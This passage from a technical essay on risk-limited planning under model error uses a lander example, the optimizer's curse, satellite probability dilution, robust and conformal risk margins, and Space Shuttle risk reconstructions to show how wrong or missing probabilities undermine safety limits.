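A risk limit applies to a calculated risk, so it protects the lander only to the extent that the probabilities in the calculation are accurate. The designers may list the right hidden cases, firm and soft ground, but still get the probabilities wrong. They could misjudge how common soft ground is, how accurate the radar is, or how often a direct descent crashes on soft ground.

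The table shows how two fixed plans perform when the probabilities are wrong. Under the full-budget plan, the agent descends directly after every "firm" reading and after 47.4% of "soft" ones. The other plan, "direct only after firm", leaves 1.62 percentage points of the 3% risk budget unused.

| What is actually true | Full-budget plan: total risk | Full-budget plan: risk on soft ground | "Direct only after firm": total risk | "Direct only after firm": risk on soft ground |
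|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 3.0% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Soft ground has probability 0.4, not 0.2 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Radar is right 70% of the time, not 90% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| Direct descent crashes 40% of the time on soft ground, not 20% | 5.1% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| All three errors at once | 10.9% | 25.6% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

The full-budget plan uses the entire risk limit, so even a tiny underestimate of the risk puts it over. "Direct only after firm" stays within the limit even if any one of these errors is as large as it can be. Its total risk would be 2.9% if all the ground were soft, 2.9% if the radar were no better than a coin flip, and 2.98% if every direct descent on soft ground ended in a crash. The plan gives up 0.49 units of value for this protection, and only a combination of errors can push it over the limit.

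If the 3% limit applies in each hidden case, the prior no longer matters, but "direct only after firm" meets the limit by only 0.1 percentage points and breaks it once the radar's accuracy falls below 89.5%. A limit applied after every observation also depends on the prior, because the prior affects the agent's belief. If soft ground really has probability 0.4, a "soft" reading means an 85.7% chance of soft ground instead of 69.2%, and a plan designed for exactly 3% risk after that reading has a 3.5% risk.

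*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test for sensor errors. Its algorithm takes a finished policy and a minimum acceptable value, and finds the largest δ for which the policy still reaches that value when every observation probability may be off by up to δ. Increasing δ cannot improve the worst case, so the algorithm can search by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. When the test is applied to crash risk, the policy "direct only after firm" tolerates a δ of 42.6 percentage points under the average limit, but only 0.5 points under a 3% limit in each case.

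The answer can also depend on whether the sensor error stays fixed or changes with the history of the mission. Assuming a changing error is more pessimistic but makes the computation easier. Kraske and colleagues' algorithm for changing errors runs in polynomial time, while the one for fixed errors may take exponential time. Their programs handled problems with tens of thousands of states. The method doesn't cover errors in the prior or in the crash rates.

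### Why optimization makes errors worse

Optimization makes a model's errors more harmful, because an optimizer tends to select plans that look safer than they are, even if the model overestimates risk as often as it underestimates it. Smith and Winkler (2006) prove in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

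Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options with the same true value, each estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 such options, it would be about 2 too high. The overestimate shrinks when one option is better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average overestimate of 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, even though the chooser then picks the best option 73% of the time.

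The same thing happens with estimates of risk. Suppose the lander can choose among ten sites, each with a true crash risk of 4%, and a survey gives an unbiased estimate of each risk with a standard error of one percentage point. Any single site would wrongly pass the 3% limit 16% of the time. At least one of the ten would pass 82% of the time, and the lowest of the ten estimates would average 2.5%.

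Risk allocation adds to the problem because it takes risk where the planner expects to gain the most per unit of risk. If a direct descent on soft ground crashes 40% of the time instead of the assumed 20%, the full-budget plan exceeds its risk limit by 2.1 percentage points. Four fifths of that excess comes from direct descents after "soft" readings, where the planner used the last of its risk budget. With the correct crash rate, it would have allowed them after 17.4% of those readings instead of 47.4%.

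The lander's approach past the ridge has a similar weakness. The optimized split put the lander 23.6 meters from the ridge, compared with 30.9 meters under the equal split. If the position error has a standard deviation of 12 meters instead of 10, the risk at the ridge is 2.5% under the optimized split and 0.5% under the equal one. The mission team set aside 1% for the whole approach. The risk that an equal split leaves unused also protects against a bad model, which is a reason to hesitate before using it up.

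Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to adjust each estimate toward what is typical. If earlier surveys suggest that landing sites have an average risk of 4% with a standard deviation of one point, and the new survey's error has the same standard deviation, the adjusted figure lies halfway between the estimate and 4%. A site estimated at 2.5% is then adjusted to 3.25% and fails the limit. Some good sites fail as well, and the adjustment is only as good as the assumption about typical sites. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions an overlapping paper from 2007 that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the data help to determine what is typical.

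A simpler check is to re-estimate the chosen plan's risk with fresh data. This removes the selection bias, but the plan may fail the check, and a team that keeps choosing and rechecking plans until one passes brings the bias back.

### When worse data make a plan look safer

Errors can also mislead when the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. Satellite operators estimate how close two objects will pass and calculate the probability of a collision. As tracking data get worse, this probability first rises, but past a certain point it falls, an effect known as probability dilution.

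Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain why. A collision happens only if the true distance between the objects is less than their combined radius R. Spreading the probability over a larger area leaves less of it inside that small circle. If the position error has standard deviation S in each direction, the calculated probability is highest when the data point to a direct hit, and even then it is only

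$$P_{\max} = 1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}.$$

When S is ten times R, as is common in practice, the probability of collision cannot exceed 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety even if the satellites are about to collide.

Suppose the lander's map places a boulder exactly at the planned landing spot, and the lander crashes if it comes down within 5 meters of the boulder's center. If the map's error is 20 meters in each direction, the calculated risk is 3.1%, just over the limit. If the error is 40 meters, the risk is 0.8%. The less accurate map makes the site acceptable, and no boulder position on that map could make a site fail.

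A Bayesian could reply that 0.8% is correct, because if the boulder's true position is spread as the calculation assumes, only 0.8% of such landings will hit it. That is a good answer for someone who cares about the average over many landings. Balch and colleagues care instead about the chance of failing to detect a collision that is about to happen. The disagreement resembles the one between limiting the average risk and limiting the risk in each hidden case.

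A lower alarm threshold does not solve the problem. A group at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center treated any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated how often this threshold would catch an impending head-on collision:

| Position error compared with combined radius | Collisions flagged as high risk |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 91.2% |
| 20 times | 64.8% |
| More than 33.7 times | 0% |

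For two objects with a combined radius of 5 meters, the threshold catches nothing until the position error falls below about 170 meters.

They also prove that the problem extends beyond satellites. For any continuous probability distribution that represents ignorance about a fixed quantity, there is a region around the true value so small that the distribution nearly always assigns it almost no probability. The distribution therefore nearly always assigns high confidence to the false statement that the true value lies outside this region. This matters when someone needs to know about such a small region, as is the case with collisions.

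Their remedy is to draw a region around each estimated position that contains the true position with a chosen reliability, and to maneuver if the regions overlap. For the boulder, a region with 97% reliability has a radius of 53 meters with the better map and 106 meters with the worse one. The hazard radius adds 5 meters, so the lander must aim at least 58 or 111 meters from the boulder's estimated position. It then hits the boulder at most 3% of the time, wherever the boulder is. Poor data now lead to wider margins, but operators with poor data must make many maneuvers that turn out to be unnecessary. The guarantee still holds only if operators know how large their errors tend to be.

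### Limits that hold for a range of models

If the designers doubt their numbers, they can require the plan to meet its limit under every set of numbers they consider plausible. A distributionally robust chance constraint does this for whole probability distributions:

$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(\text{the plan succeeds}) \ge 1 - \Delta,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set, contains all the distributions the plan must guard against. A limit in each hidden case is an example in which the set contains every prior but only one crash rate for each case.

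The loss in value depends on the size of the set. Suppose the lander's designers allow for a probability of soft ground up to 0.3, a radar accuracy down to 80%, and a crash rate for direct descents on soft ground up to 30%. The best plan that keeps the risk at or below 3% throughout this range makes a direct descent after every "firm" reading and after 3.7% of "soft" ones. If the original numbers are right, this plan has a risk of 1.5% and a value of 9.00, compared with 9.45 for the full-budget plan. If the designers widen the range to 0.4, 70% and 40%, the lander can make a direct descent after only 43% of "firm" readings and never after a "soft" one, and the value falls to 7.26.

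Designers build ambiguity sets in two main ways. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) includes every distribution with a given mean and covariance, and also covers cases where the designer knows only bounds on them. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) includes every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the one observed in the data. This distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

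Knowing only the mean and covariance requires a much larger margin. In the ridge example, it raised the lander's margin from 31 meters to 316. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) accepts larger margins because the noise in its spacecraft model is generally not Gaussian. It also uses the union bound to split the joint limit equally, which increases the margins further. At the ridge, a single requirement allotted the whole 1% would need a margin of only 99.5 meters.

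Separate robust limits can also make a plan guard against impossible combinations, because each requirement may have a different worst distribution and the plan must withstand all of them at once. The guarantee covers only distributions inside the set, so a designer who shrinks the set until the plan looks acceptable gives up most of the protection.

Conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst outcomes, is not a substitute for a robust limit, because it guards only against severe outcomes that the model already includes and can make errors in the model matter more. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* evaluates each action on the worst fraction α of the belief, and its bound on the effect of belief errors grows in proportion to 1/α. Using the worst 5% multiplies that bound by 20. This factor applies once, whereas in some earlier methods it compounds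 at every step. If the designer can bound the difference between an approximate model and the true one, *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* converts the approximate model's tail risk into upper and lower bounds on the true tail risk.

### Margins from past errors

Conformal calibration avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution by taking the margin directly from past errors. The designer collects prediction errors from m earlier flights, sorts them, and picks a margin that all but r of them stay within. If the next flight is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that any ordering of the flights is equally likely, its error exceeds the margin with probability at most

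$$\frac{r+1}{m+1}.$$

With 99 past approaches, a margin equal to the largest error gives a 1% risk.

That 1% is an average over the sets of 99 flights the designer might have collected. There is a 37% chance that the errors in the collected set are small enough to produce a margin that leaves the true risk above 1%. To be 95% confident that the true risk is at most 1%, the designer needs 299 past flights. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the average guarantee requires only that the errors be exchangeable. For the guarantee with a stated confidence, the paper assumes that the errors are independent and come from the same distribution.

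Splitting the risk budget requires more data. If each of the lander's ten approach requirements gets a 0.1% share, and the designer wants 95% confidence in all ten together, the designer needs about 5,300 past flights under the union bound. Calibrating a single margin on the largest error in each flight would need only the original 299, but all ten requirements would have the same margin.

Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, tested three ways of dividing a 22% risk budget among four prediction steps. A simple linear model predicted the output of a noisy, slightly nonlinear system over those steps. Calafiore repeated the calibration with 1,000 independent sets of 120 prediction tasks each. A controller then chose the largest constant input that kept the predicted output, plus the margin, below a limit.

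| Risk shares, steps 1 to 4 | Average risk of leaving the margins | Average input | Average risk of breaking the output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| 5.5% each | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| 7%, 6%, 5%, 4% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The total risk of leaving the margins barely changed, but allowing more risk at the later steps instead of the earlier ones let the controller use a 47% larger input, with seven times the risk of breaking the output limit. The output probably came closest to its limit at the later steps, so a smaller margin was most useful there.

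All three splits used far less than the 22% budget, mostly because the samples were small. By the formula above, the risks at the four steps add up to 10/121, or 8.3%, on average. The difference between 22% and 8.3% comes from requiring about 91% to 93% confidence with only 120 tasks. Overlap between failures at different steps, which the union bound ignores, accounts for the remaining two percentage points of the gap.

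The weakest assumption is that past and future errors are exchangeable, which a planner can violate by using the margins. Suppose the lander's past errors come from flights with gentle steering corrections. If a new margin leads to a plan with stronger corrections, the old errors no longer represent the new flights. Collecting new errors changes the margin, which changes the plan again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) identifies this circular dependence in settings where other agents react to the planner, and addresses it by updating the policy in stages with margins that allow for the resulting shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with deployment conditions that differ from the calibration data for other reasons.

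Robust versions of conformal calibration enlarge the margin to cover a shift of limited size. In the simplest version, if the change in conditions can raise the probability of any event by at most half a percentage point, the designer calibrates for 0.5% risk to guarantee at most 1%. This doubles the data needed for 95% confidence, from 299 flights to 598. The designer also needs a bound on the shift and cannot get one from the old data.

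### Checking the limit in simulation

When real flights are scarce, designers can simulate them. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary trajectory and train a neural network to adjust the planned controls and the feedback around it. The method accepts any uncertainty that a computer can sample. To check a 5% limit, it runs many simulated flights and penalizes the network if the 95th-percentile result for any requirement breaks that requirement.

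In a test of the method on a 349-day transfer from Earth to Mars, 95% of 100,000 simulated flights needed a velocity change of at most 12.66 km/s. This is 25.8% more than the 10.06 km/s needed when nothing goes wrong, but 5.5% less than an earlier robust method needed. Every simulated flight arrived within the region where Mars's gravity dominates. When the initial errors followed a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one with the same mean and variance, the 95% requirement rose to 13.08 km/s, so it depended on more than the mean and variance.

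Chaudhary and colleagues also trained the network without random disturbances during the flight and then tested it with them. The policy met its requirements at the expected level of disturbance. When they increased the disturbances further, the policy first broke the limit on the spread of arrival states, while flights were still reaching Mars. It was more sensitive to disturbances in position than in velocity.

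They call the resulting guarantees "empirical rather than analytic", and the guarantees depend on a realistic simulator and enough samples. Training used batches of 512 flights, which is enough for a 5% limit, where about 26 flights per batch should fail. At a 0.1% limit, only about one failure would be expected in every two batches. Testing on fresh simulated flights removes the bias from selecting a policy that did well in training, but it can't reveal an error that the simulator repeats in every flight. The failure estimates that ConstrainedZero learns from simulated runs have the same limitation.

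### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

A robust limit treats every model in its set alike, while an average over models can give too little weight to an unlikely model that correctly predicts harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise for checking the actions of AI systems. They compare it to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right about a danger. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe but can be paralyzing, so they first remove the members whose theories fit the evidence too poorly, then use the most pessimistic estimate among the rest.

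The check works as follows:

1. Give each theory a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Block an action if any remaining theory gives it a probability of harm above the threshold.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. The highest estimate of the probability of harm on the list is then at least the true probability. This guarantee holds even if the data are not independent, but it assumes the true theory has a nonzero prior and the system computes the probabilities correctly.

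Suppose the lander's designers have three theories about direct descents on soft ground, with crash rates of 20%, 40% and 100%. After some test landings, the theories have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With α at 10%, the check drops the 100% theory. It blocks the full-budget plan, which has a 5.1% risk under the 40% theory. "Direct only after firm" passes at 1.8%. But if the theories started with equal priors and the designers want a 90% guarantee, α must be below 3.3%, and the check keeps the 100% theory. "Direct only after firm" still passes, at 2.98%.

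Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a game with ten possible actions, whose average rewards depended on an unknown pattern. A reward above a certain level set off an explosion and ended the game. With α near zero, the check blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it blocked few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

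These results support the logic of the bound more than its usefulness, since the agent could do little under the settings with the strongest guarantee. The threshold also applies to each action separately. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of the game's 25 steps would set off an explosion 93% of the time, so a designer who wanted to limit the risk of the whole plan would still have to divide that limit among the steps. Moreover, the true pattern was always among the theories the agent considered.

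## When a contingency is missing from the model

Most of the remedies for bad probabilities start from a list of cases or theories, and they protect the agent only if the true one is on the list. A hidden case that nobody has listed gets no share of the risk budget. Suppose that 2% of the ground below the lander is a thin crust over a cavity, where any descent ends in a crash, and the designers know only about firm and soft ground. If the missing case has probability $q$ and the plan fails there with probability $r_{\text{missing}}$, the true risk is

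$$r_{\text{true}} = (1-q)\,r_{\text{model}} + q\,r_{\text{missing}} \;\approx\; r_{\text{model}} + q\,r_{\text{missing}}.$$

| Plan | Modeled risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full-budget plan | 3% | 4.94% |
| Direct only after "firm" | 1.38% | 3.35% |
| Always slow | 1% | 2.98% |

Every plan carries about two percentage points more risk than the designers calculated. "Always slow" still meets the 3% limit, but only by luck. Moving risk between firm and soft ground changes the first term of the formula but not the second. A 3% limit in each hidden case doesn't help either, because it guards only against priors over the listed cases, all of which give the crust a probability of zero. The radar can't correct the omission, because under Bayes' rule a prior of zero stays zero after any reading. If the crust reflects radar like firm ground, the lander will usually assign a 97.3% probability to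 firm ground.

### The Space Shuttle's risk, recalculated

The Space Shuttle shows how large the missing term can be. Before Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* takes both figures from the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the accident commission's report. Part of the gap came from ignoring data. One early study found that solid rocket boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA told the analysts to assume 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

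Decades later, NASA calculated what the risk had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) started from the Shuttle's final probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the ways an accident could happen, estimates the probability of each and combines them. This version included what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights and two fatal accidents. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Boyer, 2017) describes how the procedure starts at the end of the program and undoes the design changes one by one. For each key flight, the model then estimates the risk of the vehicle as it was, using knowledge nobody had at the time.

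News reports in February 2011 put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen (Pearlman, 2011, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*). *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the paper NASA published later that year put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for a flight near the end of the program. After the first flight, the risk rose to 1 in 10 by the fifth, probably because only the first four flights had ejection seats. The difference between 1 in 9 and 1 in 12 is small compared with the error in the managers' figure, which was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

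The flight record can test these estimates only roughly. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, so Challenger alone is strong evidence against the managers' estimate. It is too little evidence to choose between the engineers' estimate and the reconstruction. At the engineers' 1 in 100, there is a 22% chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, and at the reconstruction's 1 in 10, there is a 27% chance of one loss or none. Over all 135 flights, the values in Boyer's chart add up to between five and six expected losses, and the Shuttle had two. If those values were right, a total that low would occur about one time in ten, so the reconstruction may be somewhat too pessimistic.

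### Hazards that NASA had seen and underrated

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate how much of the early risk an assessment at the time would have missed. In the reconstruction for the first flight, they changed the entries for catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, which later destroyed Challenger, and debris striking the orbiter during ascent, which destroyed Columbia in 2003. Giving both entries their much lower present-day values, as if neither accident had happened, cuts the total risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The two underrated hazards therefore made up about 70% of the risk. By the 25th flight, the true risk was about five times what a careful assessment would have found.

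Engineers already knew that the booster's O-ring seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six earlier foam strikes like the one that crippled Columbia, beginning in June 1983. NASA dismissed the third as an accepted risk and failed to notice the fourth and fifth. The sixth came three months before Columbia's last launch, and NASA did not label it an anomaly. Six harmless strikes were weak evidence of safety. Even if each strike had a 1 in 4 chance of destroying the orbiter, there would be an 18% chance of six strikes without a loss.

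Flight software is closer to a contingency that was missing entirely. NASA added it to the risk assessment only after an analysis that Orr contributed to, and it then ranked seventh among the dangers of the first flight, at 1 in 600. When Challenger launched, the software still contained more than 300 errors that engineers found over the next 25 years, though most could not have killed a crew.

Hamlin found that the risk fell little as NASA gained experience over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents, which made the main dangers obvious. The risk could also rise. In the 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More debris then hit the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that total risk rose by about 80%.

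### Keeping part of the limit in reserve

Engineers routinely hold back some of a project's budget, schedule and mass allowance for surprises. Benjamin and colleagues propose doing the same with risk. The safety threshold $T$ is the highest tolerable probability of loss from all causes when a system first operates. Part of it becomes a margin for unknown and underappreciated risks, and the assessed risks have to fit into the rest. If the unassessed risk is $m$ times the assessed risk, then

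$$r_{\text{known}} + m\,r_{\text{known}} \le T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_{\text{known}} \le \frac{T}{1+m}.$$

For a system like the Shuttle, they suggest a margin ratio $m$ of about 4. With a threshold of 1 in 100, the known risks could then total at most 1 in 500, leaving four fifths of the limit in reserve. The Shuttle's known risks on its first flight came to 1 in 42, which is about 12 times that maximum and 2.4 times the full threshold. The same ratio would turn the 1 in 30 threshold for an Artemis landing mission into a limit of 1 in 150 on known risks.

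The suggested ratio depends on the technology and on how the organization works. The last two columns apply it to the lander's 3% limit.

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Limit on known risk | Lander's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights, and risk has leveled off | 3% | Full-budget plan, value 9.45 |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | 1.5% | Direct after "firm" and 3.5% of "soft" readings, value 9.00 |
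| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, or heavy pressure and new technology with safety first | 1% | Always slow, value 6 |
| About 4 | Heavy time pressure, new technology, safety not first | 0.6% | None |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond experience | 0.3% | None |

In the last two rows even a slow descent is too risky, so the designers would have to improve the lander or cancel the landing. The reserve stops the designers from allocating part of the risk limit that the crust may already take up, but it does not make the crust safer.

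A reserve of this kind works only when the limit applies to average risk, where the reserve acts like an extra hidden case called "something else". It doesn't work when the limit applies to each hidden case separately, because nobody can show that a plan fails at most 3% of the time in a case they can't describe.

### Where the ratios come from

Most early rockets never had a risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the ratios from flight records. They counted how many launches each rocket took to accumulate ten failures. The American Atlas took 19, for an initial failure rate of 53%. They also compared the early failure rate from all causes with the part due to known risks. For the Soviet Soyuz family, the fitted curves start at 72% for all risks and 7.3% for known ones, a ratio of 10 and therefore a margin ratio of 9. Atlas had a margin ratio of about 2. Delta's was close to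 zero because its predecessor, Thor, had already exposed most of the early faults. The guidelines still assign a cautious 1 to systems of that kind.

The figure for nuclear power is similar. The first modern risk assessment of American reactors, from 1975, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide, or one in about 5,000, four times the predicted rate. The comparison is loose, since two of the three accidents happened outside the United States. Benjamin and colleagues argue that, of the three, only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk.

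They express the reserve as a multiple of known risk because a good repair often prevents more than the failure that prompted it. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also revealed damage from micrometeoroids. They acknowledge that this argument fails for narrow repairs. A team that fixed one listed fault and halved its assessed risk would also halve its reserve, even if every unlisted danger remained. Deleting a scenario from the assessment would also shrink the reserve, so the ratios apply only to assessments that don't deliberately omit an important source of risk.

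### Early flights and the shrinking reserve

New rockets fail far more often than established ones. In Benjamin and colleagues' data on 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches.

*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers more recent American rockets from developers with at least five previous successful launches. Of 151 first and second flights of new or substantially modified models since 1980, 15 failed. Risk assessments tend to miss these failures because the assessments describe a mature vehicle, for which testing and flights have already exposed most design errors, faulty installation and poor quality control.

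Their remedy mixes the two sources of evidence:

$$p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,p_e,$$

where $p_0$ is the assessed failure probability, $p_e$ is the early-flight probability from historical records, and $f$ is the share of early risk that testing and proven parts have not removed. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket, $p_e$ is 13.4%. If the assessment gives 1% and $f$ is a quarter, the estimate for the first flight is 4.1%. Proven parts can justify a lower figure. Giving the boosters, the upper-stage engines and some steering equipment credit for five earlier flights reduces the 13.4% to 9.0%.

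In both papers, the extra risk falls with experience, but at very different rates. Benjamin and colleagues find that total risk halves after about 40 flights. Cross and Vesely's estimate falls from 1 in 7 to 1 in 75 after ten flights. Their estimate assumes that all ten succeed and applies to modern rockets from experienced companies, while the slower rate comes mostly from pioneering vehicles that failed repeatedly.

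With the slower rate, the two curves fitted to the Shuttle give a margin ratio of 4.9 at the start, 2.7 after 40 flights and 1.3 after 80. Under a total limit of 1 in 100, the limit on known risks would loosen from about 1 in 590 to 1 in 370 and then to 1 in 230.

Shrinking the reserve on this schedule would have been a mistake for the Shuttle. The smooth curve shows total risk falling by 36% over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin's reconstruction shows almost no improvement over that period. NASA would have relaxed its limit on known risks by about a third just before the Challenger accident. A safer rule would release part of the reserve only when engineers find and fix a hazard, not after every safe return.

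### Borrowing a reserve from other programs

The suggested ratios rest mainly on three rocket families and the Shuttle, and Cross and Vesely note that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier vehicle did. The ratios run from 0 to 9, so the choice among them can change the limit on known risk tenfold. To choose a row, a program must judge its own management, and few programs will admit that they put schedule ahead of safety.

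Benjamin and colleagues' best reply is that having no reserve also amounts to an estimate, namely that the unassessed risks are small, which the histories contradict. The group offers the ratios as guidelines and invites programs to substitute better data. A ratio of 4 may be wrong for a particular lander, but zero seems unlikely to be a better guess for one that has never flown.

As a launch program gains flight experience, it can also replace evidence borrowed from other rockets with its own. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, combined earlier rockets' rates of improvement with the Falcon 9's record of 18 successes followed by one failure. They estimated a 93.8% chance of success on the next flight. If the escape system saved the crew 80% to 90% of the time, the risk to a crew during ascent would be between 1 in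 160 and 1 in 81, far above NASA's limit of 1 in 1,000.

In this forecast, the borrowed evidence outweighed the Falcon 9's own record, which fit a rocket that was getting slightly worse because its only failure came last. The rocket's own results would gradually come to matter more. Even so, it would have had to keep succeeding until flight 129 for the average estimate to reach 99.3%, the reliability that the limit required if 85% of escapes succeeded.

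### Finding a case nobody has imagined

An agent can't design a test for a danger it has not thought of, and keeping a reserve doesn't help it work out what to look for. It can still test the whole system, because a crash in a test landing counts whatever its cause. However, to be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3%, it would need 99 test landings without a crash, all on the same mix of ground. Benjamin and colleagues note that realistic tests of complete space systems usually cost too much to demonstrate low probabilities this way.

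A few unusual tests can still expose a missing case, even if they weren't designed to look for it. In September 1981, the crew of the second Shuttle flight was practicing an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when all four primary flight computers locked up. The cause was a software error that had also been present on the first mission. The error would occur only if all three main engines failed, the last two about a second apart, and Orr puts its probability below 1 in 240.

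An agent can also watch for observations that fit none of its listed cases. Suppose the lander's designers give "something else" a 2% prior. The radar then returns a double echo that firm or soft ground would produce 0.1% of the time. If they guess that an unlisted kind of ground would produce it 10% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "something else" from 2% to 67%, and a lander with enough fuel should abort the descent. Even a guess of 1% would raise the probability to 17%. Without the extra case, the lander would have to attribute the echo to firm or soft ground and continue, much as NASA dismissed the foam strike of June 1992 as an accepted risk and kept flying.
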